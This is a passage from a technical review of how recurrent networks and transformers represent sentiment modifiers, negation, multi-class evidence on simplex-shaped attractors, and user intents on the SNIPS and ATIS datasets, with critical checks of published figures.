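In the two-number system, PCA can give a low rank to a variable that matters. Suppose p is spread evenly between −5 and 5, giving it a variance of 8.3. If one word in 25 is "extremely", and m is 1 straight after it and 0 otherwise, m has a variance of 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.04. That is less than half a percent of the total, yet m determines whether the next word counts once or twice. PCA ranks directions by how much the state moves along them, regardless of how strongly the computation responds to that movement. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines importance as variance × sensitivity. In the language model GPT-2, two of 768 dimensions held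 90% of the variance at one layer, but keeping only those two ruined the model's predictions.

Components with little variance can also matter in other recurrent networks. Hawes and Nolan (*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, 2026) trained a network to find a reward on a track by tracking how far it had moved. Its sixth principal component held only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping that component cut performance by 93% on trials without a cue. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, 2023) found that networks with large output weights may produce their output almost entirely outside the leading components. In one such network, the top two components accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the output.

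Training can create this imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedforward network that learned to classify inputs perfectly by both an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature accounted for over half the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%. Features the network learned earlier tended to account for more variance. A sentiment network may favour single-word valence for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

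### Removing the subspace from the Yelp network

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether the Yelp network needs the modifier directions by removing the state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace at every step. They gave the network three short reviews that called a film "awesome", "extremely awesome" or "not awesome". The intact network gave the three reviews different scores. With the component removed, its scores for all three followed nearly the same path, but it still added up the valence of the individual words.

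Across the whole test set, removing the subspace reduced accuracy about as much as shuffling the words did. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace made almost no difference, but this control is fairly weak, because three random directions in a large state space contain little of the state's movement. A stronger control would have moved the state equally far in other directions. The network could still integrate ordinary words, which is better evidence that the damage was specific.

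The modifier subspace also explains the extra weight on a review's opening words. The network's learned starting state lies partly within this subspace, and its barcode resembles that of "extremely", so the network processes the first words of every review as if they followed an intensifier. Removing this part of the starting state lowered accuracy slightly, while removing a random two-dimensional subspace did not.

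A different mechanism gives the final words extra weight. Each valence word also excites two other modes, with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens, which temporarily add to the score. A linear system could also produce this effect, because the input Jacobian doesn't have to change.

### Teaching the rules to a word counter

If these mechanisms account for the network's advantage, adding them to a bag-of-words model should recover most of it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built such models in the form

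score = b + Σ_t [β(x_t) + g(t) β_mod(x_t)]

The first term is each word's usual weight. The strength g(t) rises after a modifier and then decays exponentially, and β_mod holds separate weights that apply only while a modifier is active. Each of 400 modifiers had its own strength and time constant. The formula shows one set of modifier weights, but the researchers used three. They also trained a simpler version in which modifiers could only scale a word's usual weight, and versions that treated the start and end of the text as modifiers.

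| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With start and end effects, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers that scale the usual weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, start and end effects, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| Best recurrent network | 95.84% (GRU) | 91.59% (LSTM) |

On Yelp, the fullest model closed 2.06 points of the 2.27-point gap between bag of words and the GRU, or about 91%. On IMDB, it closed only about 60% of the gap between bag of words and the LSTM, although it did better than the other three recurrent networks.

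Letting modifiers only scale the usual weights recovered about 52% of the gap on Yelp, while giving them separate weights recovered about 81%. With scaling alone, "not" can flip or shrink the weights of the words it modifies, but only by the same factor for every word. The larger gain from separate weights supports the interpretation drawn from the barcodes, that a modifier's effect depends on which word follows.

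The researchers trained these models from scratch on the reviews, so the results show that rules of this kind are enough for most of the accuracy, but not that the GRU uses the same weights. Other descriptions also fit the behaviour. *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022) finds terms for short word sequences inside RNN hidden states, and in these terms "not" weakens an adjective while "very" strengthens it. This could be another description of the same computation. The removal tests are therefore important because they act on the trained network itself.

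### Negation in transformers

Transformers must also combine "not" with the words that follow it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) measured how negation changes a word's sentiment along a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. They compared the negated word's sentiment at layers 1 and 10 in 27 examples such as "Don't doubt it". The sign flipped in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how they computed the direction.

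Later studies traced some of the steps. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that attention first carries "not" to the position of the word it negates. Middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". To a lesser extent, they also suppress the negated concept. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that negation shifts the vector at the end of a question in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Like the recurrent network's deflection, the shift works by changing later processing. It weakens retrieval of the original answer and favours another answer of the same type.

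Language models often mishandle negation. When asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model may still answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of such cases, and more often when they had been confident in it. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%. Zhou and colleagues attribute similar errors in smaller models to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. Blocking that attention in Mistral-7B raised its accuracy on negated prompts from 45.2% to 65.9%.

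## More than two classes: how the data set shapes the state space

A line attractor can hold one running total, which is enough to classify a text as positive or negative. It cannot hold separate totals for four classes, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business and science. In 2020, Aitken and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks on real and artificial texts with several classes. They found that the networks still added up evidence word by word, but on attractors with more dimensions. The number of dimensions and the shape of the attractor depended on how the classes were related in the training data.

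### Why three classes need only two numbers

The obvious guess is one running total per class, so three dimensions for three classes. The networks used two. The reason lies in the softmax function, which turns the scores y_1, …, y_N into probabilities:

p_i = e^{y_i} / Σ_j e^{y_j}

Adding the same amount c to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by e^c, which cancels.

Suppose a story contains five words typical of sport, three typical of business and one typical of world affairs, and each word adds one to its class's score. The scores (5, 3, 1) give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A longer story with scores of (15, 13, 11) gives the same probabilities, because the differences between the scores are the same. N scores have only N−1 independent differences, so a network that sorts texts into N exclusive classes needs to keep only N−1 numbers.

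The total amount of evidence is irrelevant under simple assumptions, so it can be discarded. Suppose that the classes are equally common, that words occur independently, and that each sports word is e (about 2.7) times as likely in a sports story as in any other story, with the same ratio for the other classes. By Bayes' rule, each sports word then multiplies the odds in favour of sport by e, which corresponds to adding one to the score. One word of each kind therefore leaves the odds unchanged.

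The same cancellation occurs geometrically when three readout vectors of equal length lie in a plane, 120° apart, so that r_1 + r_2 + r_3 = 0, and each evidence word pushes the state along its own class's vector. The shorter story leaves the state at 5r_1 + 3r_2 + r_3 = 4r_1 + 2r_2. The longer story leaves it at the same point, since 15r_1 + 13r_2 + 11r_3 = 4r_1 + 2r_2.

Training favours this arrangement. For each training text, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to score i is p_i − t_i, where p_i is the predicted probability of class i, and t_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the readout vectors, and a penalty on large weights shrinks that sum toward zero. N vectors that sum to zero span at most N−1 dimensions.

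A text whose evidence all favours one class moves the state farthest in that class's direction, and a text with mixed evidence leaves it somewhere in between. With two classes the states therefore fill a line segment, as in the sentiment networks. With three classes they fill a triangle, and with four they fill a tetrahedron. These shapes are all simplexes.

### From an artificial language to news stories

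Aitken and colleagues invented a language to study the mechanism without the complications of English. It had one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. They generated random phrases and labelled each with the class whose evidence word occurred most often. In networks trained on three classes, the first two principal components accounted for more than 97% of the variance of the hidden states, and the states formed a triangle. Each evidence word moved the state along the readout vector of its class, while the neutral word hardly moved it.

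The linearization around the fixed points of the three-class networks had two slow modes, and the other modes decayed much faster. The plane therefore holds evidence in two directions, as the line in the sentiment networks does in one. In both cases, the flat shape alone doesn't show that the network integrates.

Networks trained on real news from the AG News data set produced the same shapes. Their states formed a line with two topics, a triangle with three and a tetrahedron with four. As a network read an item about an Olympic champion leaving hospital, its state moved toward the sports corner. Networks trained on encyclopedia entries from DBPedia also followed the rule of N−1 dimensions for N classes, with dimensions counted at the 95% variance threshold.

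Part of this result would hold for any softmax classifier, recurrent or not, because such a classifier uses only N−1 combinations of its final state to choose a class. The recurrent networks also have hidden states that vary little in other directions, and N−1 modes that last through a document. The softmax guarantees neither of these properties.

Feedforward classifiers reach a related arrangement known as neural collapse. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala and Andreeva, 2026) describes how training until the loss approaches zero draws all the training examples of a class to a single corner of a regular simplex. With N classes, the simplex needs at least N−1 feature dimensions. A language model has far more possible next tokens than dimensions, so no such simplex fits and other shapes appear. In the recurrent triangle, unlike in neural collapse, the interior matters, because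 a half-read story sits at the point that corresponds to the evidence so far.

### Star ratings and a prediction from word counts

Review ratings from one to five stars are also mutually exclusive classes, so the N−1 rule predicts four dimensions, but networks trained to predict these ratings used only two. Aitken and colleagues interpret the two dimensions as sentiment, from negative to positive, and intensity, from lukewarm to emphatic. They attribute the lower number of dimensions to correlations between the classes, since a four-star review resembles a five-star review much more than it resembles a one-star review, whereas no news topic lies between two others.

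The second dimension lets the network become more certain of three stars as it reads more lukewarm words. A single line could still sort texts into five ordered ratings. If s is the position on the line, the ratings run from −2 to 2, and rating k gets the score ks − k²/2, then the rating nearest to s scores highest. But a review that says "okay" six times would sit at the middle of the line, in the same place as a review with no evidence.

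The researchers could predict the number of dimensions before training a network, using latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique for finding the main patterns in a table of word counts. Its central step, the singular value decomposition, finds these patterns much as PCA finds the main directions of variation in a cloud of states. This invented table gives the number of times each word occurs in equal-sized samples of reviews.

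| Rating | awful | okay | superb | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 stars | 9 | 6 | 1 | 60 |
| 3 stars | 4 | 8 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 stars | 1 | 6 | 9 | 60 |
| 5 stars | 0 | 0 | 16 | 60 |

Subtracting each column's average removes "the" entirely, since it is equally common everywhere. The one-star row becomes (10, −4, −6) for the other three words. Every row is now a mixture of just two patterns:

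sentiment × (−4, 0, 4) + intensity × (1, −2, 1)

The sentiment values for one to five stars are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the intensity values are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. Sentiment accounts for about 79% of the variance in the table and intensity for the other 21%, so two dimensions are needed to reach 95%. If the five classes were instead unrelated topics, each with its own word that occurred ten times in that topic and never elsewhere, four patterns would each account for 25% of the variance. We would therefore predict from the word counts that the star ratings produce a plane and the topics a four-dimensional simplex, though both tasks have five exclusive labels.

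The intensity values depend entirely on the rating, so intensity may not be a separate quality. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), gives this doubt some support. They derive the geometry of word vectors from how often pairs of words occur near each other, and count LSA among the methods that learn from such statistics alone. For words on an open-ended scale, such as historical years, they prove that if co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the distance between two words on the scale, the components are waves along it. The slowest wave rises from one end to the other, and the next is symmetric about the middle, like the intensity values above. A single ordered scale can therefore produce a second axis if its words lie along a curve.

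Individual reviews can still spread across the whole plane. In the toy table, "awful" moves the state by (−4, 1), "superb" by (4, 1) and "okay" by (0, −2). A review with one "awful" and one "superb" ends at (0, 2), and a review with two uses of "okay" ends at (0, −4). Both are neutral in sentiment, but they lie on opposite sides of the line. So the average review of each rating may follow a curve while single reviews scatter around it.

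Karkada and colleagues also show that such geometry does not depend on a few pairs of words occurring together. The months of the year form a circle in the word vectors, and at moderate numbers of dimensions the circle remained after the researchers deleted every sentence containing two month names. Many other words vary with the season and carry the same information. A similar redundancy in reviews could explain why crude word counts predict a network's geometry so well.

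### Labels that can occur together

In a multi-label task, a text can have several labels at once, as when a comment is both grateful and amused. Each label usually has its own output, p_i = 1/(1 + e^{−y_i}), instead of sharing one softmax with the others. Adding the same amount to all the scores now raises every probability, so no dimension is redundant and N independent labels need N numbers. Aitken and colleagues found that the states formed a square for two labels, with a corner for each combination: neither, the first only, the second only, and both. Three labels give a cube, and more give a hypercube.

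For natural data they used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments tagged with emotions, and balanced the classes before training. Balancing matters because most of these comments have only one tag. Suppose that 45% of comments have only the first label, 45% have only the second, 5% have both and 5% have neither. One label then nearly determines the other, and 90% of the variance in the two labels lies along the difference between them. A network trained on such data gains little from using more than a line, because the labels are almost exclusive. When all four combinations are equally common, the variance divides evenly between the two directions and the network needs the square. The hypercube therefore results from independent labels, and allowing several labels per text is not enough to produce it.

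The state space depends on the loss function as well as the data. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, analysed classifiers whose loss sums one softmax term for each of an example's labels. Under idealized assumptions about the features, they proved that the best solution places examples with several labels at a scaled average of the corresponding single-label positions. An example with two labels then lies in a direction between two corners of a simplex, whereas the square gives it its own corner.

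The number of dimensions also doesn't have to grow with the number of labels. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) gave networks noisy observations of a hidden point and had them answer many yes-or-no questions at once about whether the point was above various lines. They proved that an optimal network must encode an estimate of the point if the observations are noisy and the questions cover all D of the point's dimensions. RNNs trained on points in a plane stored this estimate on a two-dimensional continuous attractor. Six questions about a point in a plane therefore require only two dimensions, whereas six independent emotions would require a six-dimensional hypercube.

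### How training changes the count

Word counts show which distinctions the data contain, and training determines which of them a network keeps. The L2 penalty, a common form of regularization, adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, so each direction that the network maintains increases the penalty. Aitken and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty collapses the state space into fewer dimensions. In the toy star-rating table, intensity would be lost first, since it explains much less than sentiment, and the plane would shrink to a line. With five equally distinct topics, no direction matters less than the others. The measured dimension therefore depends partly on which directions reduce prediction error enough to offset the penalty, and two networks trained on the same reviews may differ in it.

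The length of training could also matter. Neural collapse theory predicts the same simplex for any balanced set of mutually exclusive labels, however similar their meanings, which appears to contradict the plane found for star ratings. Experiments with transformers in *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) suggest how to reconcile the two. The simplest artificial language in the paper had 800 training examples and eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Early in training, examples that shared a colour or a shape had similar representations, although nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle and a red square had anything in common. By 10,000 passes through the data, this structure had weakened in the largest model and the representations had moved toward equal separation.

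A recurrent network trained on reviews probably stays in the earlier regime. The wording of three-star and four-star reviews overlaps, so the network can't bring its loss near zero without memorizing individual reviews. If it did memorize them, the theory predicts that its final states would leave the plane and move toward the corners of a four-dimensional simplex. *Structure Before Collapse* does not test this prediction on recurrent networks, so for them it remains a conjecture.

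### Counting dimensions in other networks

The N−1 rule has predicted the number of dimensions better for balanced, unrelated topics than for classes in general. In networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues often found fewer than the six dimensions it predicts.

The 95% threshold can lower the count. A regular simplex with 21 corners spreads its variance over 20 directions, at 5% each, so 19 components already reach the threshold. With seven intents, five equal components out of six would hold only 83% of the variance, so the threshold alone can't explain that result, though unequal distances between the classes could.

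Tasks in which a network must track probabilities instead of labels provide a stricter test. Suppose a hidden process, in one of d states at any moment, generates a sequence of symbols. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The probabilities sum to one, so the belief state lies in a simplex and has only d−1 free numbers, just as a classifier needs only relative scores. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs trained to predict such sequences all arranged their states in the predicted geometry, including that of a three-state process called Mess3.

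In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional description, into a single stream of 432 symbols. Nothing in the symbols indicated that there were five parts. A joint code, which treats every combination of hidden states as a separate case, would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would need only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. Transformers needed 11 components to reach 95% of the variance, where the joint code would have needed 135. As with the simplex and the hypercube, the number of dimensions grows multiplicatively when every combination is a separate case, but only additively when the parts are represented independently.

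The results for recurrent networks only partly matched those for transformers. Narrow vanilla RNNs came close, needing 10 components. In wider networks, the variance spread more smoothly over the components, which made the count less clear, and in LSTMs this began at smaller sizes. All the recurrent networks still contained linear maps to the five belief states, and their variance always looked more like that of the separate code than the joint one. Shai and colleagues also corrupted some symbols at random, which made separate tracking lose information. The transformers still used about 10 dimensions at first and added more later in training. A low dimension can therefore reflect a bias in the training process as well as what the task requires.

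The geometry also appears in large language models that were not trained on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden processes, chosen because such models predict them well. Linear maps recovered the belief states from the models' activity with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then intervened on the part of the activity that held the belief state. Substituting an unrelated point in the simplex made the predictions much worse, while substituting appropriate belief states left them about as good as before.

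### Where counting words is enough

LSA ignores word order, so its success reflects the data sets as much as the networks. A story with many sports words is usually about sport, whatever order the words are in. For such texts, a network that adds up relative evidence is close to the best available solution. A word-count table and a trained network can agree on the dimensions because both depend on the same counts. Their agreement doesn't show how a network handles a phrase such as "not good". A 95% threshold could also miss the low-variance modifier directions that the network uses for such phrases.

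Some tasks require more than adding up the evidence from each word. Two sentences with the same words in a different order may need different translations, and a language model must predict the next word, which depends on grammar as well as topic. Aitken and colleagues left translation and language modelling to future work. A year later, several of the same researchers studied tasks that turn one sequence into another, in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Cao and colleagues, 2021). They divided each hidden state into a temporal component, which depends only on the position in the sequence, and an input-driven component, which depends only on the word. Which component the networks relied on more depended on the task. An accumulator of relative class scores doesn't need the temporal component, since a sports word counts the same wherever it appears, but a network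 that must align the words of two sentences may need their positions.

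## Detecting a user's intent: clusters of states and rare classes

In intent detection, a network must work out what a user wants, such as to hear a song, get a weather forecast or rate a book. A request to a voice assistant may contain only five words, while a news story gives a network dozens of words of evidence about its topic. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues studied intent detection in January 2026 with small vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, extending their 2024 paper.

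The researchers used two data sets. SNIPS has 14,484 English requests to voice assistants, divided almost equally among seven intents. ATIS has 5,871 real requests for information about air travel, with 26 intents, but 73.7% of the requests belong to one intent, "flight". On SNIPS, the network's final states formed a compact cluster for each intent. On ATIS, the clusters of many rare intents broke down, and the researchers used how they did so to diagnose the network's errors.

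### A request as a trajectory

A GRU with 16 hidden units should classify "Play twenties on Groove Shark" as a request to play music. Its state starts at the zero vector and updates once for each of the five words. In the plot of leading principal components, the state moves from this starting point to the edge of the region that the network uses. For "Rate Mus of Kerbridge a one", the state starts at the same point and ends in a different part of that edge. The readout scores the seven intents using only the state after the last word.

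In this GRU, the centres of the final clusters lie 4.75 from the starting point on average, and a typical final state lies 0.75 from the centre of its cluster. To reach a centre in five words, the state must move at least 0.95 per word on average, which is more than the typical radius of a cluster. A single word therefore matters far more in a five-word input than in a 175-word review.

The example doesn't show how the network interprets names. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) used the same request but kept only 1,000 of the data set's roughly 10,500 words. So "Groove" and "Shark" may well have reached that paper's network as the same placeholder for an unknown word.

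### Seven compact clusters

The silhouette score measures how well clusters are separated. For one state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A state four times as far from the neighbouring cluster as from its own scores 0.75. A state equally far from both scores 0, and one closer to the neighbouring cluster has a negative score. The SNIPS networks' scores, averaged over the final states, were between 0.72 and 0.83. Including the states in the middle of a request lowered the score to about 0.5, as we would expect if states from different requests start close together and then diverge.

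The second measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The average similarity between each intent's readout vector and the centre of its cluster was between 0.93 and 0.96, or an angle of roughly 16° to 22°.

In networks with 20 hidden units and 10-dimensional word vectors, the GRU and the vanilla RNN needed four principal components to cover 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. The N−1 rule predicts six, but picking the right class can take fewer dimensions than keeping track of every relative score. Two dimensions would be enough if the seven clusters lay evenly around a circle, about 51° apart, each with a readout vector pointing at it. With vectors of length 1, a state at the centre of a cluster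 would then score 1 for its own intent and at most 0.62 for any other.

Some of the SNIPS evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers found the clusters with K-means, which divides points into a chosen number of compact groups without using the labels. K-means produces seven groups whenever that number is set to seven, and a high silhouette shows that the groups are compact but not that each contains a single intent. That is still likely, because the cluster centres match the readout vectors one to one and the networks classify most requests correctly.

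Close alignment is also normal for a well-trained classifier of any kind. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified classifier whose last-layer inputs can take any values within a size limit. They proved that, with balanced classes, each readout vector in the best solution is parallel to the average state of its class. This is part of neural collapse, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes the resulting decision rule as choosing the class with the nearest mean. Since the proof doesn't involve recurrence, we can learn little from alignment alone about how the words move the state.

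The clusters also lie farther from the starting point in networks with more hidden units. For three GRUs with 12, 16 and 20 units, the average distances were 4.04, 4.75 and 5.33. The researchers took this as a sign that larger layers spread information more broadly, but distance grows with the square root of the number of units even if every unit behaves the same way. Dividing the distances by this square root gives 1.17, 1.19 and 1.19, so nearly all the growth comes from adding units.

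### Three stable points for seven intents

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also searched for fixed points with the input set to zero, starting from more than 25,000 states that the networks had visited on SNIPS. They listed results for four networks.

| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla RNN, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
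| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The numbers vary with the architecture, and no network has seven stable points. In the 2024 paper, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues said that the number of intents is an upper limit on the number of attractors, but four networks are too few to establish a limit. They also said that a saddle with one unstable direction separates each pair of attractors in the 10-unit GRU. Five attractors make ten pairs, but the search found only six such saddles, so this can hold at most for neighbouring attractors.

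The list of fixed points for that GRU must also contain an error, because it has 12 entries and the number should be odd. A standard GRU keeps every unit between −1 and 1, and a continuous update that maps such a box into itself has an odd number of fixed points, except in borderline cases where an eigenvalue is exactly 1. With a single unit, for example, the graph of the update starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it crosses the diagonal an odd number of times. The table lists 21, 13 and 7 points for the other three networks. For this GRU, the search must have missed a fixed point or counted a slow point as fixed.

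These points probably don't explain how the network classifies a request of a few words. Suppose we added a long run of zero inputs to the end of every SNIPS request. If the search found all the attractors of the 16-unit GRU, every state would end up at one of three points, so the network could give at most three different answers and its accuracy could be no higher than about 43%. Since the networks do much better than this on real requests, at least four of the seven clusters must be places that the state would eventually leave, and the network reads out its answer before the state settles.

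The attractors' influence on the state by then depends on their eigenvalues. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, only 3% of a displacement remains after five steps, but with an eigenvalue of 0.95, 77% remains. The researchers used the eigenvalues to classify the points as stable or unstable but did not report time constants. The 2024 paper left the role of the fixed points to future work.

The search may also have rejected the points that matter most for short requests, because it accepted only points with q below 10^-8. At a point where the state drifts by 0.01 per step, q is 5,000 times that tolerance, yet the state would move only 0.05 during a five-word request, far less than the radius of a cluster. A sheet of such points could hold evidence for the length of a request, like the attractors in the topic classifiers, and this search would miss it. The isolated attractors and saddles might therefore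 be only part of the network's structure, which might resemble that of the earlier networks more closely than it seems to.

Because some saddles have several unstable directions, the researchers suggested that the network's state visits a hierarchy of points in turn as it processes a request. They did not measure how close the trajectories come to the saddles. An experiment like the one on the three-bit memory could test the idea. One such experiment would gradually change the vector for "play" into the vector for "rate" and check whether the state passes near a saddle when the answer changes.

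### When three-quarters of the requests are about flights

For ATIS, the researchers trained a GRU with 64 hidden units and 64-dimensional word vectors. The standard training set contains 22 of the 26 intents, and six of those have no examples in the test set, which leaves 16 to analyse. The network correctly classified 93.7% of the 888 test requests with these 16 intents, compared with 71.2% for always answering "flight".

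Overall accuracy conceals the failures on rare intents, so the researchers also calculated an F1 score for each intent. F1 combines precision, the share of the network's answers for an intent that are right, with recall, the share of that intent's requests that the network finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network's F1 was 0.97 for "flight" but 0.00 for "meal", which had six training examples. The unweighted average F1 over the 16 intents was 0.69.

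Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues propose that, for successful classification, the network must bring requests with the same intent to a region of their own, and the readout vector for that intent must point at that region. They measured separation with the silhouette score and alignment with cosine similarity, and identified four patterns. The table gives an example of each.

| Pattern | Intent | Training requests | Test requests | F1 | Silhouette | Cosine similarity |
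|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated and aligned | flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Neither | meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Separated but poorly aligned | flight_no | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Aligned but poorly separated | aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |

The states for "meal" lie in a dense region shared with other rare intents. The states for flight number requests ("flight_no") form a reasonable cluster, but the readout vector points well away from it, and the network classifies only two of the eight requests correctly. The states for "aircraft" are on average closer to another intent's states than to one another, but the readout vector points near their centre, and the network classifies six of the nine requests correctly.

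The "aircraft" result contradicts the claim that classification requires separation, at least as the silhouette measures it. A linear readout needs a boundary with the right states on each side, but the states don't have to be compact. For example, if two parallel rows of points are each ten units long and lie one unit apart, a line between them separates them perfectly. Their average silhouette is only about 0.07, because most points in a state's own row are nearly as far away as those in the other row.

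Theory gives some reason to expect rare classes to merge. In the simplified model of Fang and colleagues, the readout vectors of all the rare classes become identical once the imbalance between common and rare classes passes a threshold. They confirmed this in image classifiers and called it minority collapse. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found a sharp threshold beyond which the states of the rare classes also merge. Below such a threshold, readout vectors can still point in the wrong direction. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) explains that, with imbalanced data, a class's average state need not line up with its readout vector.

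These results describe training examples in networks trained for a long time, but the ATIS network stopped training early and the researchers analysed its states on test requests. Alternatively, six training examples may be too few to teach a network how people ask about meals. Measuring the silhouettes on the training requests would help distinguish these explanations. If the training requests for "meal" form a separate cluster, the network has learned them but can't generalize. If they are also mixed with other intents, minority collapse is more plausible.

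### Checking the diagnosis against its own numbers

The definitions of the four patterns include F1, so the patterns sort the intents partly by the outcome they are supposed to explain. A fairer test is how well each measure predicts F1 across all 16 intents. From the published figures, the correlation with F1 is 0.83 for alignment and 0.52 for separation. The correlation is 0.71 for the logarithm of the number of training examples, which therefore predicts F1 better than separation does.

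Alignment does seem to add something to the count. Four intents have between 19 and 21 training examples.

| Intent | Training requests | Cosine similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| airport | 20 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| flight+airfare | 21 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| distance | 20 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| city | 19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The number of examples can't explain why the network handles "airport" so much better than "distance", but their alignment differs in the direction that would explain it. "City" doesn't fit this pattern, but it has only six test requests, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change its score considerably. The label "flight+airfare" covers requests for both flights and airfares, so its states might lie between two large clusters for reasons unrelated to rarity.

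Two intents fit none of the patterns. "Ground_fare" has poor separation (−0.07) and fairly good alignment (0.80), like "aircraft", but its F1 is only 0.53. "Quantity" has the best separation of all 16 intents (0.77) and good alignment (0.88), yet its F1 is 0.55. The network correctly labelled all three "quantity" requests in the test set but also gave this label to five requests with other intents. Neither measure can detect this kind of error, because each depends on where an intent's own requests end up, not on which other requests receive its label. Together the measures might explain recall, but they leave out much of what determines precision.

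Small test sets make several of the other scores unreliable. "Flight_time" has a single test request, which the network got right, so its F1 is 1.00. Its silhouette is set to 0.00 by convention because a cluster with one member has no internal distances, and this isn't evidence of poor separation. The researchers nevertheless count "flight_time" among the intents that succeed through alignment without separation. The network missed all six "meal" requests, but this doesn't establish that it can't recognize them, since a network that recognized a third of all such requests would still miss six in a row about 9% of the time.

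Another problem is that the researchers calculated both measures within only nine principal components, which together covered 95% of the variance. "Meal" makes up only 0.7% of the test requests. Even if its states lay as far from the overall average as a typical state does, and in a direction of their own, that direction would hold less than 1% of the variance. The projection could therefore discard the dimensions that distinguish a rare intent, as the top two components did with the modifier directions in the sentiment networks. The network's readout uses all 64 dimensions, so the low alignment for "flight_no" may partly come from measuring the angle in only nine.

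Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the readout vectors. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that image classifiers learn longer readout vectors for classes with more training examples. Suppose a state of length 1 points exactly along a rare intent's readout vector, which also has length 1, so the rare intent scores 1. If the readout vector for "flight" has length 2.5 and lies 60° away from the state, "flight" gets a higher score, 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. A similar difference in length could explain the result for "ground_fare", but the published measures can't show whether it does.

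The ATIS diagnosis is based entirely on one trained GRU's scores for each intent, although the researchers repeated their training runs with ten random seeds. Many intents have only 6 to 20 training examples, so an intent might well show a different pattern with another seed.

### Retraining only the readout

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues call their account mechanistic, but they did not change the states or the readout vectors to see whether the errors would disappear. In a suitable earlier experiment on image classifiers, Kang and colleagues froze everything below the last layer and retrained only the readout, showing it every class equally often. On one set of 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% for classes with fewer than 20 training images and fell from 65.9% to 61.5% for classes with more than 100. The frozen layers had evidently preserved information about the rare classes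 that the original readout did not use.

In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with classifiers whose training had already corrected for class frequency. Retraining the readout still raised accuracy on rare classes by about 5 to 10 points across four image data sets.

On the ATIS network, this experiment would directly test the difference between "flight_no" and "meal". If the diagnosis based on the silhouette is right, a new readout should recover many of the flight-number requests, because their states already form a cluster. It should recover far fewer of the "meal" requests, whose states are mixed with those of other intents. If both improved equally, the diagnosis would be wrong.

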